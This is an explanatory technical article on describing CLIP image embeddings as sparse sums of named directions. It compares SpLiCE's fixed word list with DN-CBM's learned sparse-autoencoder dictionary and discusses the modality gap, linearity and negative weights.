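# Describing CLIP image embeddings with a fixed word list or with a learned sparse dictionary

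## CLIP embeddings and the idea of a sparse dictionary

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, is a neural network that OpenAI released in 2021. It turns an image or a piece of text into an embedding, which is a vector of several hundred numbers, and it gives similar embeddings to an image and a caption that fits it. Engineers use these embeddings to classify and search images and to build captioning systems and image generators. The embeddings are hard to read because usually no single number in them stands for a dog or for snow.

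One way to make an embedding readable is to write it as a weighted sum of a few named directions. The set of available directions is a dictionary, and each direction in it is an atom. In *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) start with a list of common words and short phrases and use their CLIP embeddings as atoms. In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) instead train a small network to find directions that reconstruct image embeddings well, then look for a word that fits each one.

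### How CLIP learns and classifies

CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained both from scratch on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. They first tried training a network to predict the words of each caption, but it learned slowly because many different texts can accompany the same picture. Predicting only which caption belongs to which image was easier, and it made learning about four times as efficient when both methods used the same simple text encoding.

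Training runs in batches of N pairs, with N equal to 32,768. The encoders produce an image vector x and a text vector y for each pair, and the program compares every image with every caption. The training objective rewards high similarity for the N true pairs and low similarity for the N² − N false ones. For image i the loss is

−log [ exp(xᵢ · yᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(xᵢ · yⱼ / τ) ]

and a mirror-image term does the same for each caption. The temperature τ is a number that CLIP learns along with everything else, and it ends up at 1/100. At that setting, a lead of 0.01 in similarity multiplies a caption's odds by about 2.7. What counts is therefore the difference between one caption's similarity and another's, and the absolute level matters little.

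CLIP divides each vector by its length before comparing it with others, so all embeddings lie on a sphere of radius one. The dot product of two such vectors equals the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The embeddings therefore differ only in direction, and the network cannot lower its loss just by making its vectors longer.

Zero-shot classification uses the same comparison to classify images without labeled examples for the task. To sort photographs into dogs, cats and horses, a user puts each class name into a template such as "A photo of a dog" and passes the three phrases through the text encoder. Each class's score is the dot product of its text embedding with the image embedding, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. In effect, the text embeddings are the weights of a linear classifier. The best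 CLIP model of 2021 reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition. That matched the original ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on 1.28 million labeled examples.

The wording of the phrases affects accuracy. Radford and colleagues point out that ImageNet includes both construction cranes and the birds, and that "boxer" can mean a dog or an athlete. Captions are also rarely a single word, so a bare class name is an unusual input for the text encoder. Putting the class name in a template sentence raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points, and averaging over 80 templates added another 3.5. Using the embeddings of single words as atoms brings the same two problems.

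### Concepts as directions

The case for dictionaries of this kind rests on the linear representation hypothesis, which in its usual form holds that a network encodes high-level concepts as directions in its internal space. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) states this form for language models. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) object that the hypothesis covers several different claims, and that evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for another.

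The weakest claim about how CLIP embeddings represent concepts is that a linear classifier can separate images that show a concept from images that do not. A linear probe tests this by training such a classifier on fixed embeddings. A stronger claim is that changing a concept always moves the embedding in the same direction. For example, if two photographs differ only in whether a kitchen is clean or dirty, the difference between their embeddings should point the same way as it does for every other clean-dirty pair. A sparse dictionary also requires the contributions of separate concepts to add up to the whole embedding, though the size of each contribution can vary from image to image.

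In *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023) looked for such sums in CLIP's text embeddings. For a collection of phrases such as "a green bike" and "a green house", they averaged the embeddings of all the phrases containing "green" and subtracted the average of the whole collection. They call the result an ideal word. Sums of ideal words often came close to the embeddings of the full phrases. But the ideal word for green differs from CLIP's embedding of the word "green", so concepts may well add up in CLIP even if the embeddings of dictionary words are not the right vectors to add.

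For images the evidence is more mixed. Bhalla and colleagues placed two pictures in opposite corners of a blank canvas, embedded the combined image, and fitted its embedding as a weighted sum of the two pictures' separate embeddings. The average weights fell between 0.42 and 0.48, close to the 0.5 each of a plain average. The fitted vector had a cosine of about 0.76 with the actual embedding, which leaves about 42% of the actual embedding's squared length unexplained. Part of the agreement would also appear with unrelated images, since any two CLIP image embeddings already point partly the same way.

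Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) give a broader survey in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*. They first prove, for concepts with two values and a standard training loss, that any model whose linear classifiers carry over reliably to new combinations of familiar concepts must have additive structure. They then measure how much of this structure existing models have, using image sets that vary shape, color, position and other attributes in a controlled way. After the researchers removed everything in the embeddings unrelated to the labeled concepts, one vector per concept accounted for 40 to 60% of the variance for CLIP and similar models, against 12 to 42% for a random baseline. Models with more additive structure were also better at recognizing unseen combinations.

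A concept also doesn't always keep the same direction across different kinds of image. In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) tested 46 image encoders on ten changes, including two to three and clean to dirty. Within one kind of image, such as handwritten digits or raised fingers, they found a consistent direction in 99.1% of tests. Between kinds of image, the direction carried over in only 52.2%. CLIP did better than networks trained on class labels, and its direction from two to three carried over between all the kinds of image tested. But the agreement was weak, with average cosines between 0.08 and 0.29. A single atom for "three" is therefore a fair approximation at best, and any additive description of a CLIP embedding will be incomplete.

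### Atoms, coefficients and the residual

The approaches share one formula. For an image embedding z,

z = b + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ + r

or, more briefly, z = b + Cw + r. Here c₁ to cₙ are the atoms, which form the columns of the dictionary C. Each w is a coefficient, the weight of one atom in this particular image. The vector b is a constant offset, often the average embedding, and r is the residual, the part that the sum leaves out. A sum of this kind seldom has length one, so methods usually rescale it before they put it in place of the original.

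The formula also splits a zero-shot score into a sum. The dot product of a class embedding t with z equals t · b, plus a term such as w₁(t · c₁) for each atom, plus t · r. The atom terms show how much "fur" or "snow" contributed to the score for "husky". A large residual has little effect on classification if it is nearly perpendicular to the class embeddings, but even a small one can change the predicted class when the top scores are close.

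Dictionaries for CLIP are usually overcomplete, meaning they have more atoms than the embedding has dimensions. Bhalla and colleagues use 15,000 atoms for embeddings of 512 numbers. The justification is a second hypothesis, superposition. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) describes it as the idea that a network can store many more concepts than it has dimensions if it uses nearly perpendicular directions and only a few concepts are active at a time. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 exactly perpendicular directions, but far more nearly perpendicular ones. Principal component analysis, the standard method for finding the main directions in data, cannot supply more directions than there are dimensions.

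With an overcomplete dictionary, the same embedding has many exact decompositions. For example, an invented two-dimensional space might have three atoms: "dog" at (1, 0), "spots" at (0, 1) and "dalmatian" halfway between them at (0.71, 0.71). An image embedded at (0.71, 0.71) equals 1 × "dalmatian". It also equals 0.71 × "dog" plus 0.71 × "spots", and it equals 2 × "dalmatian" minus 0.71 × "dog" minus 0.71 × "spots".

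A preference for sparsity settles most such cases by selecting the sum with the fewest nonzero coefficients, here "dalmatian" alone. The number of nonzero coefficients is usually written l0. Minimizing l0 is computationally hard, so many methods instead penalize the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which also drives most of them to zero. Sparsity can also make explanations easier to understand. Bhalla and colleagues cite research in which people best understood explanations with fewer than 32 concepts, and they recommend 10 to 30 per image.

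Requiring coefficients to be zero or positive rules out the third answer in the example, which subtracts "dog" from "dalmatian". Bhalla and colleagues argue that a negative amount of a concept rarely means anything, since "tiger" has no opposite, even if night may be the opposite of day. They also found that CLIP does not place antonyms at opposite ends of a line.

These constraints do not remove every ambiguity. If the dictionary can also change, one can mix its atoms and adjust the coefficients to compensate, leaving the sum unchanged. Yao and colleagues note that sparsity reduces this freedom but does not in general eliminate it.

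### The modality gap

CLIP's training places matching images and captions closer together than mismatched ones, but a gap remains between them. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) showed that image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the unit sphere. In CLIP, the centers of these regions are 0.82 apart, while the maximum distance between two points on the sphere is 2. Bhalla and colleagues measured the gap using cosine similarity, which averages around 0.3 between two images or two captions, but close to zero between an image and a caption.

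Liang and colleagues trace the gap to two causes. An untrained deep network squeezes its outputs into a narrow cone, and two encoders with different random starting weights produce different cones. The training loss then keeps the cones apart when the temperature is low. To separate the two effects, they trained two small CLIP models from scratch. The first started with a gap of 1.19 and ended with 1.30. They removed nearly all of the second model's gap before training, and it grew back to 0.75.

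Later work disputes the causes of the gap. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports experiments that removed all the suspected causes, including the separate cones, and still produced a gap, which suggests that the contrastive loss causes it. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) reviews other explanations, including too little training and captions that leave out much of what the image shows.

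Zero-shot classification works in spite of the gap because it only compares text embeddings with one another. If every class embedding contains the same shift away from the images, the shift adds the same amount to every score and leaves the order unchanged. But when an image embedding is rebuilt as a sum of text embeddings, the sum has to reproduce the shift too. Adding word vectors with positive weights gives only directions that lie among those words, and the image embeddings lie elsewhere. Bhalla and colleagues list conditions that together guarantee a sparse, nonnegative decomposition into words. The gap violates one of these conditions, which is that both encoders give the same vector for the same content. Their method therefore subtracts the average image embedding from the images and the average word embedding from the words before the decomposition.

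Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026), in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, go further and claim that the gap makes it impossible to fully reconstruct image embeddings from text. This claim is too strong for linear sums in general. Fifteen thousand word vectors almost certainly span a 512-dimensional space, so with enough positive and negative coefficients they could rebuild any embedding exactly. The gap becomes an obstacle because the coefficients have to be few and positive.

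Closing the gap between CLIP's image and text embeddings does not reliably improve classification. When Liang and colleagues moved the two sets of embeddings closer together or farther apart, performance improved on some tasks with a wider gap and on others with a narrower one. The gap also affects learned atoms when a method names each atom by its nearest word embedding, because the method must then compare embeddings across the gap.

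### The choice at issue

Fitting a sparse dictionary means making the squared length of z − Cw small while keeping w sparse. In a fixed-vocabulary decomposition such as SpLiCE, C consists of word embeddings, so only each image's coefficients have to be found. Rao and colleagues learn C as well, in a method called DN-CBM. They find the atoms by training a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds embeddings from a few active units. They then name the atoms and use them in a concept bottleneck model, a classifier that decides only from scores on named concepts. They learn the atoms before naming them because CLIP isn't guaranteed to detect a concept that somebody listed in advance.

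Other methods change the embedding or the criterion for a good reconstruction. One of them, GRACE, by Peirone and colleagues, keeps a word list but requires only that the rebuilt embeddings preserve the similarities among images and that each stay closest to its own original.

| Approach | What is fixed | What is learned | When names enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed vocabulary: SpLiCE (Bhalla and colleagues) | CLIP, the word list and the atoms | Nothing in advance; a solver finds the coefficients for each image | Before decomposition, with the choice of words |
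| Learned dictionary: DN-CBM (Rao and colleagues) | CLIP, and a word list that serves only for naming | The atoms, and an encoder that computes the coefficients | After training, from the word embedding nearest to each atom |
| Changed embedding or objective: GRACE (Peirone and colleagues) | CLIP and the word list | A gate that adjusts each word's weight, and a rotation of the word embeddings toward the images | Before training, with the choice of words |

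Researchers disagree about the merits of these approaches on five points:

- Fidelity is how much of the embedding, and of CLIP's performance on tasks, remains when the sparse sum takes its place.
- The vocabulary sets a limit because every method can report only those concepts for which someone has supplied a word, as an atom or as a label.
- Names are accurate if the images in which an atom has a large coefficient really contain what its name describes.
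- Stability is whether the same atoms and coefficients come back after a change of random seed, training images or word list.
- Causal use depends on whether ablation, such as setting the coefficient for "glasses" to zero, changes the model's decisions about glasses and leaves its other decisions alone.

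## The case for a vocabulary fixed in advance

Bhalla and colleagues build their dictionary from words so that people can read a decomposition as soon as the solver has finished. The atom called "snow" is the CLIP embedding of the word "snow", so nobody has to work out afterward what it stands for. But the name doesn't guarantee that images with a large "snow" coefficient contain any snow.

Bhalla and colleagues object that methods that find directions first have trouble naming them. These methods need labeled examples of each concept, people to interpret visualizations, or searches through the network that take a lot of computation. Visualizations can also mislead, according to research they cite. DN-CBM, the learned-dictionary method of Rao and colleagues, avoids these steps by automatically naming each direction with the nearest word. The objection therefore applies to DN-CBM only where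 the nearest word is the wrong name.

A fixed vocabulary also needs no training. Bhalla and colleagues take their words from ordinary web captions and use the same list for every task. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes SpLiCE as primarily an interpretation method, since it leaves CLIP unchanged and needs no classifier of its own.

In *What Does Prompt Learning Change?*, Kamiya, Kera and Kawamoto (2026) used SpLiCE's kind of dictionary rather than a sparse autoencoder, pointing out that labeling an autoencoder's latents remains a separate step. They studied prompt learning, which replaces the words around a class name, such as "A photo of a", with vectors fitted to a particular task. A fixed word list let them describe each class in the same terms before and after training. On average, only 1.6 of a class's ten highest-weighted words stayed in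 the top ten.

Their examples also show that a description made of readable atoms can be unintelligible. For a class of satellite images called "Annual Crop Land", the words "farmland" and "crops" had large coefficients before training, but "defend" and "baseman" ranked high instead afterward. Kamiya and colleagues caution that the decomposition may cause some of this change, because similar words can replace one another.

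### IP-OMP, an earlier method

Chattopadhyay, Pilgrim and Vidal (2023) used text embeddings as atoms before SpLiCE did, in *Information Maximization Perspective of Orthogonal Matching Pursuit with Applications to Explainable AI*. Their algorithm, IP-OMP, is a variant of orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP), a standard method that selects atoms one at a time. OMP takes the atom most similar to the image embedding, fits its coefficient and subtracts the result. It then finds the atom most similar to what remains, refits all the coefficients together, and repeats until it has the desired number of atoms. IP-OMP changes the selection rule slightly, so that each step adds the atom that reduces the error most.

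The phrases came from earlier work in which the language model GPT-3 listed important features of each class in a dataset. There were 128 phrases for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and 4,523 for the thousand classes of ImageNet. Finding the coefficients required no training, but Chattopadhyay and colleagues then trained a separate linear classifier on them for each dataset and each number of phrases per image. Accuracy on ImageNet was about 63% with nine phrases per image and leveled off at about 70% with around 50.

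IP-OMP allows negative weights. In one example, it gives a photograph of a tiger positive weights on "black and white striped fur" and "prey animal" and negative weights on "salty flavor" and "witch". Bhalla and colleagues criticize the negative weights and argue that the phrases are too complex to serve as units of meaning. "A mottled gray and white coat", from the decomposition of a snow leopard image, contains at least three ideas. SpLiCE therefore uses common words and short phrases, and gives them only positive weights.

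*Enhancing Performance of Explainable AI Models with Constrained Concept Refinement* (2025) starts from a baseline closely related to IP-OMP, but optimizes the concept embeddings instead of keeping them fixed. An adjusted embedding is no longer exactly CLIP's embedding of the concept's name, which weakens the main argument for starting with words.

### How SpLiCE decomposes an image

The vocabulary comes from the captions of LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million image-caption pairs from the web. After filtering out sexual and other unsafe material, Bhalla and colleagues take the 10,000 most common single words and the 5,000 most common two-word phrases. They remove near-duplicates, meaning entries whose embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.9. CLIP's text encoder embeds each entry once. The phrases let a single atom stand for a combination, such as "black dog" or "macro shot".

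The next step deals with the modality gap. SpLiCE subtracts one average from the image embeddings and another from the word embeddings, and rescales every vector to length one. For an image embedding z and the average image embedding μ, the centered embedding is

z′ = (z − μ) / ‖z − μ‖

where ‖ ‖ stands for the length of a vector. The image average comes from MSCOCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, and the word average comes from the vocabulary. After centering, the average cosine is zero for pairs of images, pairs of texts and mixed pairs alike.

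Centering could remove useful information, so Bhalla and colleagues checked what it removes by decomposing the average image embedding. They obtained "flickr", "posed", "pics", "angle view" and "last post". These words mostly describe online photographs in general, so little specific content seems to be lost. The MSCOCO average would be a worse match for X-rays or satellite images, and subtracting it would leave part of what those images share in every embedding.

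The ideal decomposition would use the fewest words that bring the reconstruction's cosine with z′ above a chosen level. SpLiCE solves an easier problem and chooses the coefficients w that minimize

‖Cw − z′‖² + 2λ(w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ), with every w at least zero

where the columns of C are the centered word embeddings. The first term is the squared error. The second is a penalty on the total weight, and λ sets its strength. This is a nonnegative version of the Lasso, a standard statistical method for fitting a sum with few terms. In practice, Bhalla and colleagues set λ to around 0.2 or 0.3, which leaves 5 to 20 words for most images.

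Any Lasso solver that accepts the nonnegativity condition will work, and Bhalla and colleagues use the one in the scikit-learn library. For large collections, they wrote a solver that runs on graphics processors and uses ADMM, the alternating direction method of multipliers. ADMM alternates between a step that reduces the squared error and a step that subtracts a fixed amount from each coefficient and sets any negative result to zero. Each step produces its own set of coefficients, and the program repeats both steps until the two sets nearly agree, which takes fewer than 1,000 rounds for a batch of 1,024 images. Both solvers gave about the same zero-shot accuracy and reconstruction quality.

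The coefficients are the explanation. To get back an ordinary CLIP embedding, SpLiCE rescales the sum Cw to length one, adds the average image embedding μ, and rescales again. The first rescaling is needed because the penalty makes the sum too short.

This last step is an approximation even if the words fit perfectly. Kamiya and colleagues point out that centering discards the length of z − μ, which an exact inversion would need. The average cosine of about 0.3 between images before centering implies a typical length of about 0.84. SpLiCE uses a length of one, so it gives the content specific to an image somewhat more weight, relative to the average, than the original embedding did.

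### A worked example with "tiger" and "animal"

An invented example with two words in two dimensions shows how the penalty selects words. After centering, let "tiger" be (1, 0), "animal" be (0.8, 0.6) and the image be (0.9968, 0.08), all of length one. The image has a cosine of 0.9968 with "tiger" and 0.845 with "animal", so both words fit it well. Without a penalty, the best fit uses both words and is exact: 0.890 × "tiger" plus 0.133 × "animal".

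Now set λ to 0.25 and suppose that only "tiger" has a weight. The objective is then

(w − 0.9968)² + 0.08² + 0.5w

Setting the derivative to zero gives w = 0.9968 − 0.25 = 0.747. Subtracting 0.747 × "tiger" from the image leaves a residual of (0.25, 0.08).

It remains to check whether adding some "animal" would lower the objective. A tiny increase in the weight of an atom c reduces the squared error at a rate of 2(c · r), where r is the residual, and raises the penalty at a rate of 2λ. The increase pays only if c · r is greater than λ. At the best solution, therefore, every atom satisfies one of two conditions:

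c · r = λ if its coefficient is positive

c · r ≤ λ if its coefficient is zero

For "tiger", the product is 1 × 0.25 + 0 × 0.08 = 0.25, which equals λ as required. For "animal", it is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.08 = 0.248, which is just below λ, so the coefficient of "animal" is exactly zero. The objective is 0.442, compared with 0.512 for the exact fit with both words.

The zero depends on the strength of the penalty, and "animal" returns as soon as λ falls below 0.24:

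| λ | "tiger" | "animal" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.890 | 0.133 |
| 0.10 | 0.835 | 0.078 |
| 0.20 | 0.779 | 0.022 |
| 0.25 | 0.747 | 0 |

A zero coefficient is weak evidence that something is missing from a picture. "Animal" describes a picture of a tiger well, but its coefficient can be zero because "tiger" already accounts for most of what the two words share. This is often fine in a short description, since readers can infer "animal" from "tiger". But someone who searches a collection for every image with a positive weight on "animal" would miss the picture.

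A positive coefficient also understates how well its word fits. The residual's dot product with every selected word equals λ, so it is still 0.25 for "tiger". The residual therefore includes content that belongs to the selected words, as well as content for which the vocabulary has no word.

### When an exact decomposition exists

SpLiCE will return some set of words for any embedding, even a meaningless one. Bhalla and colleagues therefore ask what would have to be true for an image embedding to be a sparse, positive sum of word embeddings. They imagine that every image and caption arises from two ingredients. One is a list ω = (ω₁, …, ωₙ) of the amounts of each concept, none of them negative. The other, ε, covers everything that is not a matter of meaning, such as lighting and camera angle for an image or sentence structure for a caption. The proof then uses five conditions:

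- Sparsity: only a few of the amounts in ω are above zero for any one image.
- Invariance: the encoders ignore ε, so a cat photographed from two angles has the same embedding.
- Linearity: the embedding is a linear function of ω, so the contributions of separate concepts add up.
- Alignment: an image and a text with the same ω have the same embedding.
- Single words: the text that expresses one concept and nothing else is the word for that concept.

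The proof takes a few lines. By invariance, the embedding of an image depends only on ω and can be written F(ω). Let eᵢ be the list with a 1 for concept i and zeros elsewhere, so that ω = ω₁e₁ + … + ωₙeₙ. Linearity then gives

F(ω) = ω₁F(e₁) + … + ωₙF(eₙ)

Each F(eᵢ) is the image embedding of a pure concept. Alignment makes it equal to the text embedding of the same concept, and the single-word condition makes that text embedding the embedding of one word, cᵢ. An image's embedding is therefore ω₁c₁ + … + ωₙcₙ. The coefficients are the amounts of the concepts, so none are negative, and few are above zero because of sparsity.

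Bhalla and colleagues concede that CLIP does not meet all of these conditions exactly. Alignment fails because of the modality gap, which centering reduces but does not remove. They also think invariance fails, because CLIP embeddings contain some "noise" unrelated to meaning. They use this to explain why SpLiCE reconstructs the embeddings poorly but preserves much of their classification accuracy.

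Two of the other conditions are also open to doubt. CLIP scales every embedding to length one, so doubling all the amounts in ω cannot double the embedding, and linearity can at most hold before that scaling. Trager and colleagues' ideal word for "green" differs from CLIP's embedding of the word, which counts against the single-word condition.

Even if all five conditions held, the proof would show only that a suitable decomposition exists, not that the Lasso finds it. In the worked example, suppose the true amounts are 0.890 of "tiger" and 0.133 of "animal". Both amounts are positive, and the two words in these amounts add up exactly to the image embedding, but at a penalty of 0.25 SpLiCE still returns "tiger" alone. Recovering the true amounts would require further conditions on how similar the words are and how strong the penalty is.

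### How far CLIP is linear

The proof depends mostly on the assumption of linearity, which Bhalla and colleagues tested separately. When they put two pictures on one canvas, the weights were near 0.5 and the cosine was about 0.76, which leaves about 42% of the squared length unexplained. For combinations of two texts, the cosine was about 0.88, which leaves about 23% unexplained.

The weights near 0.5 show only that both pictures contribute about equally. The evidence for linearity is in the cosines. If two pictures count equally and have a cosine of 0.3, as MSCOCO images do on average, then a fitted sum with a cosine of 0.76 must have weights of about 0.47. An exact sum, rescaled to length one, would have weights of about 0.62. The check also adds whole pictures to each other, so it doesn't test whether a picture of a green bike is the sum of a vector for "green" and a vector for "bike",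 which is the kind of sum SpLiCE needs.

Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, tested both kinds of sum on computer-generated scenes with two objects. They first estimated a vector for each object by averaging the embeddings of all the scenes that contain it. The sum of the two objects' vectors accounted for 75% of the variance in CLIP's image embeddings and 90% in its text embeddings. When they instead summed vectors for separate concepts, the figure was 83% for text but fell to 30% for images.

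The image figure rose to 71% when the vectors could vary with an object's position in the scene. A word list has one vector for each word, wherever the object appears, so the 30% figure is closer to SpLiCE's situation. An image encoder with random weights reached 14% without positions and 34% with them. CLIP's image embeddings therefore have additive structure, but it is much stronger for objects than for separate attributes.

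A sum of separate concepts also leaves out which attribute belongs to which object. A red cube beside a blue sphere has the same sum as a blue cube beside a red sphere. SpLiCE's two-word phrases can help, but only for combinations common enough to be on the list. CLIP's image embeddings do contain the missing information. When Uselis and colleagues subtracted the concept vectors from the embeddings, the accuracy of linear probes at identifying the concepts fell from 94% to 5%, but their accuracy at identifying the objects, meaning the correct combinations of concepts, fell only from 96% to 85%.

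This result weakens Bhalla and colleagues' explanation of SpLiCE's poor reconstruction. They attribute it to leaving out content without meaning, but in these scenes a good deal of meaning remained after the separate concepts were removed. However, the scenes were simple and artificial, and the concept vectors were averages of image embeddings, so it is still uncertain how much of the residual has meaning in ordinary photographs.

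### Why SpLiCE bars negative weights

SpLiCE allows only positive weights because a negative amount of most concepts is hard to interpret. A negative weight on "clean" could mean "dirty", and one on "dog" could mean "no dog", but only if CLIP embeds such pairs in opposite directions. Bhalla and colleagues tested both readings by measuring the cosine similarity within pairs, which would be −1 for exact opposites. For antonyms, they used 71 pairs from MIT States, a set of images labeled with objects and their conditions. For negation, they compared each word in the vocabulary with the same word after "not".

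| Pair | Cosine before centering | Cosine after centering |
|---|---|---|
| Word and antonym | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| Word and "not" + word | 0.87 | 0.61 |

Before centering, antonyms point in much the same direction, as expected for words that appear in similar captions. After centering, they are closer to perpendicular than to opposite, and the pairs with "not" are still similar. Subtracting a word would not produce the embedding of its opposite in either case.

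Newer experiments confirm that negation has little effect on how CLIP compares texts with images. In *Similarity Is Not Logic*, Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026) ranked MSCOCO photographs by their CLIP similarity to "a" plus an object, and then to "no" plus the same object. The two rankings correlated at 0.94. For a query such as "no dog", an image without a dog should score higher than an image with one, but it did in only 11.2% of pairs. Random scores would give 50%. Four of the six models they tested came from work on negation, but the best of them reached only 19%.

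CLIP does, however, represent negation in another way, as a direction that is similar for different objects. Alshehri and colleagues took the text embedding of "not" followed by an object's name and subtracted the embedding of the name alone. The differences for different objects had an average cosine of 0.62. When they amplified the part of the "no dog" embedding that the embedding of "a dog" does not explain, the share of correctly ordered pairs rose from 12% to 66%. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also reports a negation direction in CLIP's space and uses it to improve the handling of negated queries without retraining. These results support the ban on negative weights for individual words, since a vector for "no dog" involves a separate direction as well as the word. But they also mean that CLIP has some information about negation that a list of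 ordinary words will mostly miss.

Negative weights can also correct for overlap between words. Suppose the image in the worked example lay slightly on the other side of "tiger", at (0.9968, −0.08). Its cosine with "animal" would still be 0.75, yet the exact fit would be 1.10 × "tiger" minus 0.133 × "animal". The negative term only cancels the part of "tiger" that overshoots, but a reader could take it to mean that the tiger is not an animal.

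Chattopadhyay and colleagues see some value in negative weights. In their snow leopard example, "a striped coat" and "a white throat" have negative weights, and they suggest that the absence of these features helps a classifier tell the animal from other big cats. In SpLiCE, centering makes zero stand for the average photograph, so a negative weight on "people" could mean that an image has less to do with people than most. But the weight could instead be a correction for another word, and the coefficient alone isn't enough to tell which it is.

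Bhalla and colleagues also removed each constraint in turn and measured the effect on zero-shot accuracy, on the cosine similarity between rebuilt and original embeddings, and on relevance. They measured relevance by comparing the words SpLiCE selected with those in human captions of the same images. Allowing negative weights improved the cosine similarity slightly but made the words less relevant. People rarely mention in a caption what a picture does not contain, so this measure favors positive weights. The result confirms that negatively weighted words tend to name absent things, but it can't show that such words are useless to a reader.

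The evidence for centering is clearer than the evidence for barring negative weights. Barring negative weights makes SpLiCE's reconstructions slightly less accurate but its explanations easier to read. Leaving out centering made all three measures worse, with less accurate reconstructions and explanations that were harder to read.

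## The case for learning directions first and naming them afterward

Rao and colleagues object to concept lists written in advance because nobody can guarantee that CLIP detects the concepts on them. CLIP's text encoder returns an embedding for any word, including words for things that its image encoder cannot recognize. A user therefore can't tell from the dot product of a word's embedding and an image embedding whether CLIP has detected the concept or the two vectors merely overlap. To avoid this problem, Rao and colleagues first look for the directions that make up the image embeddings, then name them, and only then train a classifier.

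Rao and colleagues mainly criticize earlier concept bottleneck models, which researchers typically built by asking a language model such as GPT-3 for concepts relevant to a dataset's classes, then using CLIP to score each image for each concept. They point out that such lists often contain concepts that aren't visual, and that every new dataset needs its own concepts and training. SpLiCE avoids the second problem because it uses one general list for every task. The first problem affects it less because its solver gives a word a positive weight only if the word helps to rebuild the image embedding. But a word can help simply because its embedding points partly in the same direction as that of something else in the image, so the objection still partly applies.

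Atoms learned from image embeddings at least describe how those embeddings vary, but they need not mean anything to people. Rao and colleagues concede that sparsity does not guarantee meaningful atoms. They also found no very fine-grained concepts in their learned dictionary, such as the parts of a bird's body, and they attribute this to the size and nature of the training set. A learned dictionary may therefore lack concepts that CLIP detects but that the training images rarely show.

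### How DN-CBM finds its atoms

Rao and colleagues took their sparse autoencoder from *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), in which Bricken, Templeton and colleagues applied one to a language model. It has two layers. The encoder turns an image embedding z into coefficients, and the decoder turns the coefficients back into an embedding:

w = ReLU(Ez)

ẑ = Cw

The matrix E has one row for each latent. Each row's dot product with z gives that latent's value, and the function ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The columns of C are the atoms, and ẑ is the rebuilt embedding. Training adjusts E and C to reduce the average, over all training images, of

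‖Cw − z‖² + λ(w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

The second term is called the L1 penalty.

SpLiCE minimizes nearly the same expression as DN-CBM, but it keeps the atoms fixed and searches for the best coefficients for each image separately. DN-CBM learns the atoms during training, and its encoder computes each image's coefficients directly.

Training can halve the penalty without changing the sum Cw by halving every coefficient and doubling the length of every atom. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, note that Bricken and colleagues prevented this by keeping every atom at length one.

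Rao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 8,192 latents on embeddings of 1,024 numbers from a version of CLIP. They used the pictures, but not the captions, from CC3M, a set of about three million captioned pictures from the web. Training made 200 passes through the set. Some latents stop responding to any image during training, so the researchers reset these dead latents every ten passes.

Rao and colleagues tried five penalty strengths, three dictionary sizes and five learning rates, and kept the autoencoder whose rebuilt embeddings worked best for zero-shot classification on ImageNet. It had the weakest penalty and the largest dictionary of those they tried. A stronger penalty gives fewer active latents but a larger error, so choosing by accuracy favors faithful reconstructions over short descriptions. DN-CBM is also not entirely independent of its tasks, although they describe it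 that way, because ImageNet is one of the four datasets on which they later tested their classifiers.

Other people were training sparse autoencoders on CLIP at about the same time. Rao and colleagues mention Fry's *Towards Multimodal Interpretability* (2024), which examined the properties of the latents. DN-CBM added automatic names and classifiers. Independent researchers also trained an autoencoder with 81,920 latents on five million image embeddings and used it to edit the output of image generators. They found hundreds of active latents in a single image, several of them for much the same subject, and grouped similar latents to make them easier to use.

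### How DN-CBM names a latent

The names come from a list of the 20,000 most frequent English words. CLIP's text encoder T embeds each word v, and latent i receives the name

arg max over v of cos(cᵢ, T(v))

which is the word whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the latent's atom cᵢ. The printed equation has "arg min", but this is a misprint, since Rao and colleagues describe the rule as choosing the highest similarity. If latent i is the only active one, the decoder's output is a multiple of cᵢ. Naming a latent is therefore like zero-shot classification of an imaginary image that contains a single concept, with 20,000 words as the classes.

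The modality gap has little effect on how the words rank, for the same reason that zero-shot classification works despite it. But it changes the level of the similarities, which makes it hard to say how high a cosine must be before a name is trustworthy.

Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) encountered this problem in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*. Their autoencoders subtract a learned offset from each embedding before encoding it, so the researchers initially subtracted the same offset from the word embeddings. The best similarities were then only about 0.15 to 0.2. Without the subtraction, good matches scored above 0.42, but more than 95% of the words had the same best-matching latent.

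The rule also gives every latent a name, even if no word on the list fits. Rao and colleagues found in a user study that names are more accurate when the cosine is higher, which suggests using a cutoff. Zaigrajew and colleagues tried three checks, separately and together. The cosine had to exceed 0.42, the best word had to score at least twice as high as the second best, and each latent could keep only its most similar word. The second check is strict when the list has many synonyms, because a latent for birds would fail it if "bird" and "birdie" both scored well.

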